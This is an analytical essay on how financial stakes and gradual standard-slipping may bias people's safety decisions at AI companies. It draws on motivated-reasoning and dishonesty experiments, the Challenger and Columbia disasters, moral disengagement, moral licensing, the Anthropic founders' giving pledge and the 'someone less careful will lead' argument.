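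This is the best evidence that ownership can change opinions for years, but it does not show that the owners' new opinions were wrong. A family that owns its plot may have good reason to think individual effort is rewarded, because nobody can take away the house it builds. The researchers in all three studies asked about broad political or economic opinions, whereas an employee who holds equity has to judge the narrower and more awkward question of whether the company that issued her shares is behaving safely.

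### How sincere people reach convenient conclusions

The experiments suggest a common process. When the evidence is ambiguous, a person with a stake in the answer accepts welcome evidence quickly and looks for faults in unwelcome evidence, which are easy to find because most evidence has some. She does not invent facts or ignore the subject. She adds up the evidence that remains, finds that it supports her, and believes the result.

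A simple calculation shows how far a slight unfairness can take her. Suppose that the manager thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and then reads eight test reports. Four are reassuring, and each should double the odds that the model is safe. Four are worrying, and each should halve them. A fair reader ends where she began, at 50%. If the manager finds a reason to set aside two of the four worrying reports, she reaches

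odds of safe to unsafe = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 4 to 1

which is a probability of 80%. She could defend each dismissal to a colleague, since real reports do have small samples and unrealistic set-ups. Her mistake is that she looked for such flaws only in the reports she disliked.

The process works only when the evidence is ambiguous. If ten reports were worrying and one reassuring, a fair reader would put the chance that the model is safe at about 0.2%. A manager who set aside half of the worrying reports would put it at about 6%, which is far too optimistic but still too low for her to release the model.

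The standard can be ambiguous as well as the facts. In a 1979 experiment that Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff describe, one worker had worked seven hours for $25, and people had to say what another worker should get for ten hours. Equal hourly pay would give the second worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours asked for $35.24 on average, close to equal hourly pay. When the other person had worked the ten hours, they thought $30.29 was fair, about halfway between the two rules. Both rules are respectable, so nobody had to defend a rule they thought unfair.

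AI safety decisions have both kinds of ambiguity. Insurers can calculate the chance of a house fire from long records of past fires, but there is no such record for calculating the chance that a new AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. Forecasts depend on judgment about what the model can do, who might misuse it, and how well the protections will hold. An executive must also judge what a competitor would do if her company held back. The research doesn't show whether a more careful company does better to release early and keep the lead, but it suggests that people who would profit from an early release will find the argument for it more convincing than people who would not.

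The same tendency could also lead people to overestimate the danger of AI. Someone whose career or reputation depends on AI being dangerous has a stake in that conclusion, and the evidence is just as ambiguous for them. Critics' views are therefore not a neutral standard for judging shareholders' views.

Motivated reasoning can do little to distort people's judgment of whether a company ran a promised test. It can more easily affect whether they think the result was good enough, unless the commitment states the passing score in advance.

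### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in these studies stood to gain a few dollars, while a founder may stand to gain billions. The accuracy bonuses were just as small, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when both the interest and the penalty for being wrong are large. Whether bigger stakes bias people more is a separate question. An agent also held a role for only part of an afternoon, while an employee at an AI company can spend years hearing the same arguments from colleagues who own the same shares.

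Experts seem to be susceptible too, though the evidence is mixed. Critics often add that participants were doing unfamiliar tasks and that experienced people would do better, but the auditors, psychologists and debaters were all working in their own field. *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, a 1996 paper by Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang, reports a survey of union and school board negotiators in Pennsylvania, who listed the nearby districts they thought comparable with their own on teachers' pay. The unions listed better-paid districts than the school boards did. Autor points out that both sides may have chosen their lists for tactical reasons, and that the study is not an experiment.

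In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), participants took roles in a legal dispute and predicted how it would end. Only those with extensive experience of their role were too optimistic. If that result is general, laboratory studies that use unfamiliar tasks understate the problem. Experience gives people more arguments for their own side, and they may get too little feedback to learn which ones are bad. A trial lawyer hears the verdict, but a manager who releases a slightly unsafe model may never find out that only luck prevented harm.

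Founders may also be less vulnerable than the participants because several of them held strong public opinions about the dangers of AI before their shares were worth much, whereas the motorcyclists and drivers had no opinion about the case until they read it. These founders resemble the participants who read the testimony before learning their side, and whose views stayed closer together. A stake seems to have less effect on an opinion that someone formed before acquiring it.

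But the protection covers only evidence that founders and employees had already weighed. Each new model brings new test results, which they interpret while owning shares. A founder could therefore believe just as firmly that advanced AI is dangerous, and still underestimate the danger of a particular model.

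## Small steps: how standards slip without a single large breach

A manager who leans slightly toward her own interest when she judges a model will make only a small error on any single release. If she compares each decision only with the one before it, these errors can add up to a large drop in standards over many releases. Tenbrunsel and Messick call this habit the induction mechanism, one part of their slippery slope.

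### The shifting standard

The habit amounts to a rule:

accept a change if it is within a fixed distance of the last standard you accepted

Suppose an AI company promises 100 days of testing before each release, and its managers will agree to any cut of up to 10% of the current period. If they make the full cut every time, the first release gets 90 days of testing, the second 81 and the third about 73. In general,

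testing period after n releases = 100 × 0.9ⁿ days

After eight releases, the testing period has fallen from 100 days to 43. No cut exceeded 10%, and the last one removed fewer than five days, but the company has dropped more than half of the testing it promised. The same managers would have rejected a proposal to make the whole reduction at once. If they had limited the total reduction to 10% of the original 100 days, testing could never have fallen below 90.

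The rule would also let managers lengthen testing by 10% at a time. If four of the eight changes were cuts and four were increases, the company would end up with about 96 days of testing, and with six cuts and two increases, about 64. The rule therefore explains how far a standard can move, but not in which direction. A financial stake in early release could push managers toward cuts, and it would need to change only a few of their decisions.

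New employees make the original standard easier to forget. An engineer who joins after the fifth release, when the testing period has fallen from 100 days to 59, thinks of 59 days as normal and knows the original period only from an old document.

A long decline in testing time doesn't prove that standards have slipped, because testers may have automated their work and now do in 43 days what used to take 100.

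### People who cheat a little, then more

*The Slippery Slope*, the 2015 paper by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian, reports four experiments in which people had repeated chances to cheat. *How Unethical Behavior Becomes Habit* (Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh, 2014) gives figures for one of them. Participants solved problems for pay over three rounds, and cheating earned them 25 cents per problem in the first round and $2.50 in the last. Half cheated in the first round and 60% in the last. In a comparison group that could cheat only in the last round, also for $2.50, only about 30% did.

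The gap between 60% and 30% is large, but a gradual slide may not fully explain it. Half of the first group cheated in the first round, before any slide could have begun. By the last round, they also knew that nobody had stopped them. The comparison group had just been honest for two rounds, which may have given them a standard to keep to.

In another of the four experiments, participants watched dots flash on a screen and said which side of a line had more. One answer always paid more, even when it was wrong. Some participants got more and more opportunities to cheat over 50 rounds, while others got them suddenly in the last five. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalyzed the data and found that 26.1% of the gradual group and 6.5% of the sudden group cheated at every opportunity by the end. With 92 participants in all,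 that is about 12 people against 3.

Just before the end, Welsh and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with excuses, such as that nobody should blame a person for a wrong answer when the dots disappear so quickly. Reeck and Ariely conclude that gradual change led people to accept such excuses, which led to constant cheating. But everyone who ended up cheating constantly had started before answering those questions, so the excuses may have come after the cheating.

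### Lies that grow by themselves

*The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) describes an experiment by Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot in which the chance to lie stayed the same throughout. Each of 55 participants saw clear photographs of jars of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse view and was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money the jars held. In some blocks of 60 jars, the adviser earned more if the partner guessed too high, and believed the partner did not know about this incentive.

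Advisers exaggerated more and more as these blocks went on. On average they overstated the amount by about £7 when the lie cost the partner money and by about £13 when both of them gained. Advisers hardly exaggerated when a high guess would cost them money.

The researchers then ran a second experiment with 25 people, in which a lie helped either the adviser alone or the partner alone. Advisers began at similar levels of dishonesty in both cases, but their lies grew only when they gained from them. This result bears most directly on equity because it suggests that self-interest may matter less to the first lapse than to the growth in lying that follows. However, the sample and the prizes were small.

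Some participants in the first experiment did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region that helps process emotion, responded less to a lie of a given size when the person had already told more lies. A larger drop in the response predicted a larger increase in the next lie. Garrett and colleagues propose that lying feels bad at first, which holds people back, and that the feeling wears off with repetition.

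Engelmann and Fehr call the increase in dishonesty small and say the link to emotion needs more testing, for example by measuring signs of arousal while people lie. Nobody asked the participants whether they noticed their standards falling. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone says researchers need to replicate the brain result in a larger sample. Ariely co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper, this study and the reanalysis of the dots task.

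### Sliding or jumping

An average that rises smoothly can hide individuals who each jump once, at different times. Reeck and Ariely found signs of this in a new version of the dots task with 36 students and 100 trials. By the end, 19 students were giving the better-paid answer every time. One began doing so on the third trial and another on the 89th. Before they switched, these students gave the false, better-paid answer about 29% of the time, not much more than the 23% among students who never switched. In the next experiment, however, people who later switched had already been cheating far more than the others, so it is unclear how much warning there is before a switch.

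The people who cheated constantly mostly knew what they were doing. In a third experiment, they rated their own answers as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs. They also gave similar estimates to other participants of how often the better-paid side really had more dots, so their perception of the dots had not changed. They still saw the decision as a moral one, contrary to what ethical fading would predict.

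The same experiment tested a way to interrupt the process. About half of the 79 participants saw a running total of their earnings, and the rest saw how many times they had chosen each side. Of those who saw their earnings, 45.0% ended up cheating constantly, compared with 10.3% of those who saw their choices. The tally of choices covered everything participants had done since the start, whereas under the shifting-standard rule only the latest step counts.

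### When a large bribe comes first

Four experiments published by Nils Köbis and three colleagues in 2017 suggest instead that people tend to turn to corruption abruptly. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* describes the first, in which 86 students played company heads bidding in a five-round auction. Some could offer the official in charge a small bribe, a banquet invitation, and later a large one, a holiday. Others could offer the holiday at once. An official who accepted the holiday then favored that bidder in every later tie. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* explains that the two groups differed only in whether a small bribe came before the large one.

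More people offered the large bribe when no small bribe came first. The payoffs were the same in both groups, and people's opinions of how wrong the bribes were did not explain the difference.

Timing might explain why these results differ from the others. Köbis suggested to PsyPost that when decisions come in quick succession, people may prefer to take the whole benefit in one act rather than offend repeatedly. A player who has to bribe twice in a few minutes feels guilty twice. If releases are months apart, a manager has time to get used to the last shortcut before she considers another. But Garrett's participants also made their choices in quick succession, and their lies still grew, so timing can't be the only difference.

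For standards to slip gradually, the first step may also have to look innocent. A player who offers a banquet to the official about to award a contract is already bribing that official, but an adviser who says a jar holds £20 when it looks more like £18 can believe it was an honest guess. If looking innocent matters, vague standards should slip gradually, while a clear rule is more likely to hold until someone breaks it outright. A proper test would vary both the timing and the clarity of the first step, and none of these researchers did that.

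The prizes also differed. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes the large bribe as a unique chance, while Garrett's advisers faced 60 similar jars. An AI company faces both situations. Most releases resemble the one before, and for these the experiments on lying predict a gradual decline in testing. Occasionally one decision is worth far more than usual, such as when a company could launch weeks ahead of a competitor. In those cases, the bribery experiments predict an open breach by people with no record of smaller ones.

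These experiments took place in single sessions, so evidence about declines over years comes mostly from case histories and confessions. In *Inside an Academic Scandal*, Bazerman (2025) quotes the memoir of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented data for many of his papers. By his own account, Stapel began by leaving out measurements that did not fit. Later he "changed an unexpected 2 into a 4", and eventually he made up whole experiments. But people close to the case told Bazerman that the fraud began earlier than Stapel admits, perhaps with his dissertation. Offenders have a reason to describe their misconduct as gradual, because that makes its beginning look innocent.

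### Whether other people notice

Standards inside a company usually slip only if colleagues or directors let them. The best-known evidence that people overlook gradual change is Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). In its first experiment, 76 participants decided whether to approve estimates of the money in jars that each held about $10. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off.

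For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Everyone then saw the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the other group approved 24%.

A second experiment, with 74 people, tested whether the gradual rise had changed what participants believed. Participants were paid for accurate estimates of the money in further jars. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. On these figures, the gradual rise shifted people's own judgment by nearly a dollar, though not by the full four dollars.

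In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. He took part in a direct replication of one representative study, and it did not confirm the original result. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a web page about where the paper's data came from. According to that page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

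Without this paper, the idea that observers miss gradual misconduct loses its main experimental support. Vision research shows that people often miss gradual changes in what they are looking at, but a board member reading a safety report can compare it with last year's.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and concluded that managers had largely followed safety rules, while their idea of an acceptable risk changed over several years. She called this process the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

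Engineers designed the space shuttle's booster joints so that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned part of one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, studied the damage, calculated that a ring could survive much more, and kept flying. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them. In 1985 gas got past a first ring and damaged the second, which was supposed to be the backup. The NASA manager responsible for the boosters then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it for one flight after another.

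The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning behind these decisions. After one flight, a ring had burned to a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant the design was flawed. The officials were comparing the damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original requirement.

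The night before the launch fits the theory less well, because some people saw the danger and said so. With freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them. Past decisions still put the engineers at a disadvantage, because all 24 earlier flights had returned safely.

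The shuttle contractor Thiokol had a valuable contract to protect, but the NASA officials who accepted the damage year after year had government salaries that didn't depend on any one launch. The pressure on them came from an ambitious flight schedule. Standards can therefore slip even when the people responsible have no personal financial stake, and taking shares away from an AI company's managers would not remove the pressure to meet a launch date.

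A single disaster is weak evidence of how often this happens, since people rarely write books about organizations that relaxed a standard and were right to do so. The pattern did recur at NASA, however. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit the spacecraft, but pieces of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank on flight after flight, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003, when NASA had known the history of the O-rings for 17 years, a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing another seven people.

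### What to expect when companies revise their policies often

A written policy should make slipping harder, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one. But companies usually describe a revision by what has changed since the previous version, and readers who judge only that change are applying the shifting-standard rule. Eight small revisions should therefore meet less resistance than one large revision that weakens the policy by the same total amount.

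Standards also slip faster when companies revise them more often. If a company cuts its testing period by 10% at each revision and revises once a year, the period falls below half its original length in seven years. If the company revises with every release and has four releases a year, this takes less than two years.

Honest changes to a safety policy should tighten some requirements and loosen others, since experience will show that some tests are too weak and others redundant. If a financial stake is driving the changes, they should mostly loosen the requirements that can delay a release. The loosening should also tend to come when a model is about to miss a requirement, because people gain little from relaxing a rule that isn't delaying anything. Timing alone proves little, however, since testers also learn the most about whether a requirement makes sense in the months before a release.

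A company can also weaken a policy by granting exceptions instead of revising it, as NASA did with its waivers. An outsider who only counted revisions would miss this, so they would also need a record of the exceptions.

Comparing each version of a safety policy with the first would reveal a gradual slide, as the tally of answers did in the dots experiment. Outsiders can make this comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both revised their safety policies more than once. But the first version may have been a poor guess about a technology that nobody understood well. A company whose policy has changed a lot since the first version should explain the whole change to readers, and it may have good reasons for it.

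## Justifications: how people keep a good opinion of themselves

People who loosen a company's safety policy usually need to justify the change to themselves as well as to the public, because nearly everyone wants to think they are a good person. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people normally avoid doing wrong because they expect to blame themselves afterward. He called the ways they switch off this self-blame moral disengagement.

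People can justify breaking a standard without giving it up. Celia Moore describes an MBA student who condemned theft in an essay and ruled out ever committing it. Just afterward, he admitted taking a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. He said the company was greedy and the cost to it was minute, and he called his habit "a new Starbucks purchasing policy". When Moore pointed out the contradiction, he answered that taking the paper was not theft, because he wouldn't steal. She saw no sign that he was insincere. A leader of an AI company could likewise go on believing in careful testing without seeing each shortened test as a breach of that standard.

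### Eight ways to switch off self-blame

*Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) describes the eight mechanisms that Bandura proposed. Some make the act look better, some hide who is responsible, and others minimize the harm or blame the victim. The examples below are invented.

| Mechanism | What it does | What an AI leader might say (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a greater good | "Every month of delay is a month without the medicines this model could help find." |
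| Euphemistic labeling | Gives the act a harmless name | "We're moving to continuous evaluation." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside a worse one | "Our main competitor tests for half as long." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Passes responsibility to an authority | "The government saw our plan and didn't object." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility across a group | "Forty people signed off on this launch." |
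| Distortion of consequences | Plays down the harm | "Anyone could find this with a search engine." |
| Dehumanization | Treats the people harmed as not deserving ordinary concern | "Those are fringe users, and nobody designs a product around them." |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | "He clicked through three warnings first." |

Any of these sentences could be true. The competitor may really test for half as long, but that doesn't change what the company promised, and a person who stops thinking there has disengaged.

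People can also keep asking for advice until they get a justification they can truthfully cite. In the mid-2000s, Hewlett-Packard hired private detectives to find out which board member was leaking its plans to the press. The detectives impersonated board members to get their phone records. By Moore's account, senior officials kept asking the legal department whether this was lawful until they heard that it was not technically illegal, then gave that answer more weight than the more tentative advice they had received earlier. An AI executive who consults three outside reviewers about a shorter test, and afterward mentions only the one who approved, would be shifting responsibility to an adviser in a similar way.

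### Whether people who accept excuses behave worse

Moore and colleagues wrote a short questionnaire with one statement for each mechanism and asked people to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. They then checked whether people who accepted more excuses also behaved worse.

American undergraduates answered the questionnaire and, a month later, reported how often they had cheated, lied or stolen in 13 ways. The correlation between their scores and the behavior they reported was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In another study, MBA students imagined being a junior trader whose boss wanted them to fax a client fraudulent information, and 18% said they would. Each extra point on the questionnaire multiplied the odds of sending the fax by 2.15, so a student with an 18% chance of sending it would have about a 32% chance with one more point.

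The most realistic study covered 141 employees in the southeastern United States. The researchers asked a coworker and a supervisor how often each employee did things such as falsifying receipts or sharing confidential information. Both reported more of this behavior among employees who accepted more excuses, with correlations of 0.52 for coworkers and 0.47 for supervisors.

Among the undergraduates, adding the questionnaire to measures of traits such as empathy and ruthlessness modestly improved predictions of misconduct, raising the share of variation explained from 8% to 11%. The results do not show that excuses cause misconduct, because people who already cheat have a reason to agree that cheating isn't so bad. The researchers also did not test whether people accept more excuses after they acquire a financial stake, which is the claim that matters most for equity.

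Ogunfowora et al. (2021) found that misconduct was more strongly linked to euphemistic labeling than to moral justification or diffusion of responsibility. If that is right, a harmless-sounding name for a skipped test may deserve more suspicion than an argument that AI will lead to new medicines.

### When good works make cheating easier

Another justification is moral licensing, the tendency to allow oneself a lapse after doing something good or being associated with it. Association matters here because everyone at a company with a public mission shares in that mission.

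List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people for a real job and told some of them about the employer's good works, which raised the number who cheated the employer by 24%. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* explains that the workers transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance, so they could cheat by leaving with the money or falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. The article uses figures from an earlier version of the study with more than 3,000 workers. In that version, the number of cheaters rose most, by 30%, when the employer described its donation to UNICEF as a gift on the workers' behalf.

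These are relative increases. If 20 workers in every 100 would have cheated anyway, a rise of 24% means about 25 in 100.

In a second experiment, the researchers moved part of the workers' wages into the donation. Cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage, and by 53% when they moved 29%. Licensing is one possible reason, but workers may also have cheated because the smaller wage made them feel underpaid.

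Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in a similar experiment. Workers lied to their employer substantially less when it did good works, and the reduction was about as large as when workers had to sign an honor code. In both experiments, the misconduct harmed the employer. Neither covers misconduct that benefits the employer, such as an engineer cutting short a safety test so that her company can launch.

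Licensing looked better established ten years ago. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined 91 studies and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means the average person who had first done something good then behaved worse than about 62% of the people who had not (50% would mean no effect). Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies that found no effect often went unpublished. Kuper and Bott corrected for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and estimated an effect of 0.18 with one method and −0.05, which is close to zero, with another.

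Later reviews suggest that licensing may occur only in some situations. Ferguson et al. (2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 people and found reliable licensing only in studies that measured whether people then did something bad, rather than whether they did less good. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared experiments in which participants were watched with experiments in which they were not, and found an effect of 0.65 with an audience and 0.13 without. If the difference is real, licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience. People whom others have seen doing good expect the benefit of the doubt, and a company with a well-known mission may both expect it and get it.

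Whether a good deed leads to a lapse may also depend on what it costs. In her lecture slides *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly (2024) cites 2012 research in which good deeds that cost nothing led to lapses, while costly ones led people to keep behaving well. She adds that nobody understands well when each happens.

### The older theory of self-justification

Moore, like many psychologists, explains self-justification through Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. A person who believes she is honest feels uncomfortable after doing something dishonest. She can't undo the act, so she eases the discomfort by changing her opinion of it. Moore cites a 1958 study in which schoolchildren who had cheated became more lenient about cheating, especially if they had cheated for a small reward. According to the theory, a large reward gives cheaters an excuse, so they have less need to change their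 minds.

Psychologists usually test dissonance by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion. Some participants feel free to refuse, and others feel they have no choice. The theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will shift their opinions further toward the essay's position, because they can't hold anyone else responsible for writing it.

Vaidis et al. (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who had freely chosen to argue a position did not change their opinions significantly more than people who had not chosen freely. Both groups moved toward that position compared with people who wrote a neutral essay.

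Other researchers questioned how much a single failed replication shows. Sleegers et al. (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that many earlier dissonance studies were too small to be reliable. The replication tested only one type of experiment, and the low-choice participants may have felt freer than the researchers intended.

The result weakens the idea that people change their minds because they feel guilty about a free choice. Bandura's mechanisms don't depend on that idea, since people can excuse an act before they commit it, when they have nothing yet to feel guilty about. The result also fits the finding that debaters came to believe the side organizers assigned them. An AI company employee whose job is to defend a shorter testing period might come to believe in it as readily as the executive who chose it.

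### Lying that helps other people

People find justifications more easily when somebody else benefits. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of experiments in which 10,923 people worked in groups and could lie to earn more without risking punishment. On average, groups took about 36% of the extra money they could have gained by lying.

In the most common experiment, one person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and a partner then does the same. They earn money only if the two numbers match, and more for higher numbers. Honest pairs would match in about 17% of rounds, but these pairs reported a match in 52%. They reported a double six in 28% of rounds, about ten times as often as honest pairs would.

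Partners also affected each other. When the first player claimed a six in every round, 68% of second players claimed a match in every round, compared with only 26% when the first player didn't always claim a six.

Leib and colleagues explain the lying partly as kindness, because a player who refuses to lie costs her partner money. But the liars usually earned money too, so the results cannot separate kindness from greed. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which people lied more with a partner than alone, but they did not test this themselves. They found that groups of three lied no more than pairs, even though each lie helped one more person.

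Two papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote supplied 19 of the 123 experimental conditions. Most of these conditions showed unusually little lying, so leaving them out would raise the 36%. The results on how partners affected each other do not include them.

A manager at an AI company has many partners of this kind. If she delays a launch and the share price falls, her colleagues lose money on their shares, so approving the launch can feel like loyalty to them. The experiments suggest that people lie less when they think about outsiders. When lying took money from other participants or a charity, groups claimed 17.5 percentage points less of the possible gain, although this difference appeared mainly when everyone reported at the same time. The manager knows only that a launch might harm someone, whereas the players knew that their lies would.

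### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charitable causes. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledges at about $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. At the offer price of $83 a share, they would be worth about $112 billion.

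The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom. They may give to private foundations or donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors choose the final recipients later.

The founders could give away almost all their shares without losing their influence. Each founder has a say in how to cast their joint 50.1% of the votes as long as he or she keeps at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing.

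The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, a campaign that Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signers, most of them billionaires, promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the promise isn't legally binding. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of concentrated wealth, judged that eight of the 22 American signers who had died had fulfilled the pledge. The combined wealth of the 32 original American signers who were still billionaires had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation.

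A living signer who has given little has not broken the promise, because it allows gifts in a will. The pledge by Anthropic's founders could also turn out better, since it covers a specific block of shares and a larger fraction. Still, the record suggests that people who pledge a fortune often keep it for decades. If Anthropic's founders do the same, they would own most of their shares while making their hardest safety decisions.

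The pledge reduces the founders' private gain from a higher share price. If they keep it, 80 cents of every extra dollar goes to charity, and another billion barely changes what someone with several billion left can buy. On this view, the pledge removes most of the conflict of interest.

But the charitable sum rises and falls with the share price. A 10% change from the offer price adds or removes about $11 billion. For a founder who expects the money to save lives, protecting the share price feels like a duty. That motive is harder to recognize as a conflict of interest than a wish for a bigger house, and easier to state openly.

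The reason may still be a good one. If the donations would save many lives, a fair-minded person could count them when deciding whether to delay a model. She would need to say so openly, so that people with no stake in the shares or the charities could check whether she had given the donations too much weight.

Research on licensing offers only weak guidance. An unfulfilled pledge resembles the cheap good deeds that led to lapses, because it has cost its maker nothing yet. It is also made in front of an audience. But Donnelly cites a 2014 study in which people who thought of a good deed as a commitment, rather than as progress, went on to behave consistently with it. An irrevocable gift would at least prevent the donor from backing out.

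### "If we stop, someone less careful will lead"

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that if they don't build advanced AI, someone less suitable will. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's lawsuit made the email public. Anthropic has similarly defended building advanced models by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies that focus on safety should be among the leaders.

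Written out in full, the argument has five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Other companies will build advanced AI even if this one stops. To support this, a company would have to show that its rivals have the money, computing power and researchers to continue, and that neither governments nor an agreement would hold them back. It would also need evidence of how rivals would react, since some might slow down if they had less competition.
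2. Whoever took its place would be less careful. This calls for outsiders to compare the companies' safety work by the same measures. When two companies each consider the other less careful, at most one of them is right.
3. A company in the lead can make AI safer. Good evidence would be cases in which rivals copied its safety practices, or lawmakers acted on its research, and would not have done so if it had been a year behind.
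4. Its presence does not speed up the race so much that it cancels these benefits. To judge this, someone would have to estimate how much sooner rivals released their models because they were competing with it.
5. It will stay more careful while it competes. The best evidence is a record of keeping commitments when they were expensive.

An argument with this many premises is sensitive to a slight lean in one direction. Suppose that a fair reader thinks each premise is 75% likely, and that the premises are independent. The chance that all five are true is

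0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 24%

A reader with a stake who puts each premise at 90% gets about 59% for the whole argument. None of her estimates is absurd, but she thinks the argument is probably right, while the fair reader thinks it is probably wrong. In practice the premises are not fully independent, and a company might reasonably act on a 24% chance if the danger from a careless leader were great enough.

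Even if all five premises are true, they support only staying in the race. To justify releasing a model this month with two weeks of tests missing, the manager would also have to show that a two-week delay would lose the lead. She may skip this step because the larger argument is familiar and everyone around her accepts it.

Repeated use of the argument can also make the fifth premise false. If a company has promised 100 days of testing and its rival tests for 40, the company could cut its testing to 41 days and still be the more careful of the two. It could defend each cut by pointing to the rival, which Bandura calls advantageous comparison.

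The argument for staying in the race can be true and still serve as a rationalization, because its truth depends on facts about companies and governments, while whether it is a rationalization depends on why a person accepts it. The manager with $10 million in shares might accept a sound version of the argument, but if she would have accepted a much weaker one just as readily, she is right only by luck. Showing that she profits from the argument doesn't show that it is false.

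Altman made the argument in his email when he was proposing a nonprofit, and he still has no direct equity in OpenAI. Both facts count against the idea that equity led him to it. But a person can accept an argument for good reasons and later use it to justify decisions it doesn't support.

To check this, someone could ask the company before a launch how large a lead it needs and how much of that lead it would give up for more testing. A company that seeks the lead for the sake of safety should sometimes be willing to give some of it up. Anthropic's training delay in November is a mild example.

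## Whether larger stakes do more harm

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a calculation in which a person compares the gain from an offense with the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Economists have since applied this model to dishonesty in general. It predicts that people behave worse when they stand to gain more, so a founder with $20 billion in shares should be far more tempted than an employee with $10 million. Researchers have tested the prediction with prizes from a few cents to about £100,000, and with the records of public companies.

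### Lying for larger prizes

In the most common laboratory test, people roll a die or flip a coin in private and earn more for reporting some results than others. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they know what an honest group would report. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. In a game with a top prize of $1, where honest people would average 50 cents, participants took home about 62 cents.

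Abeler and colleagues conclude that the amount at stake, which ranged from a few cents to $50, made very little difference. On their scale, 0 means the group earned what honest people would earn, and 1 means that everyone claimed the top prize. The average was 0.23. Each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons between groups within the same study. Over a range of $50, these estimates add up to a fall of 0.25 and a rise of 0.15, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

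*The Truth About Lies*, a wider review of experiments on dishonesty by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, gives a cleaner answer because it includes 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a larger or a smaller prize. The larger prize increased lying only in games where one participant advises another, who loses money by believing a lie. It had no clear effect in games with dice, coins or puzzles. Lying also did not increase more in studies with a bigger difference between the two prizes.

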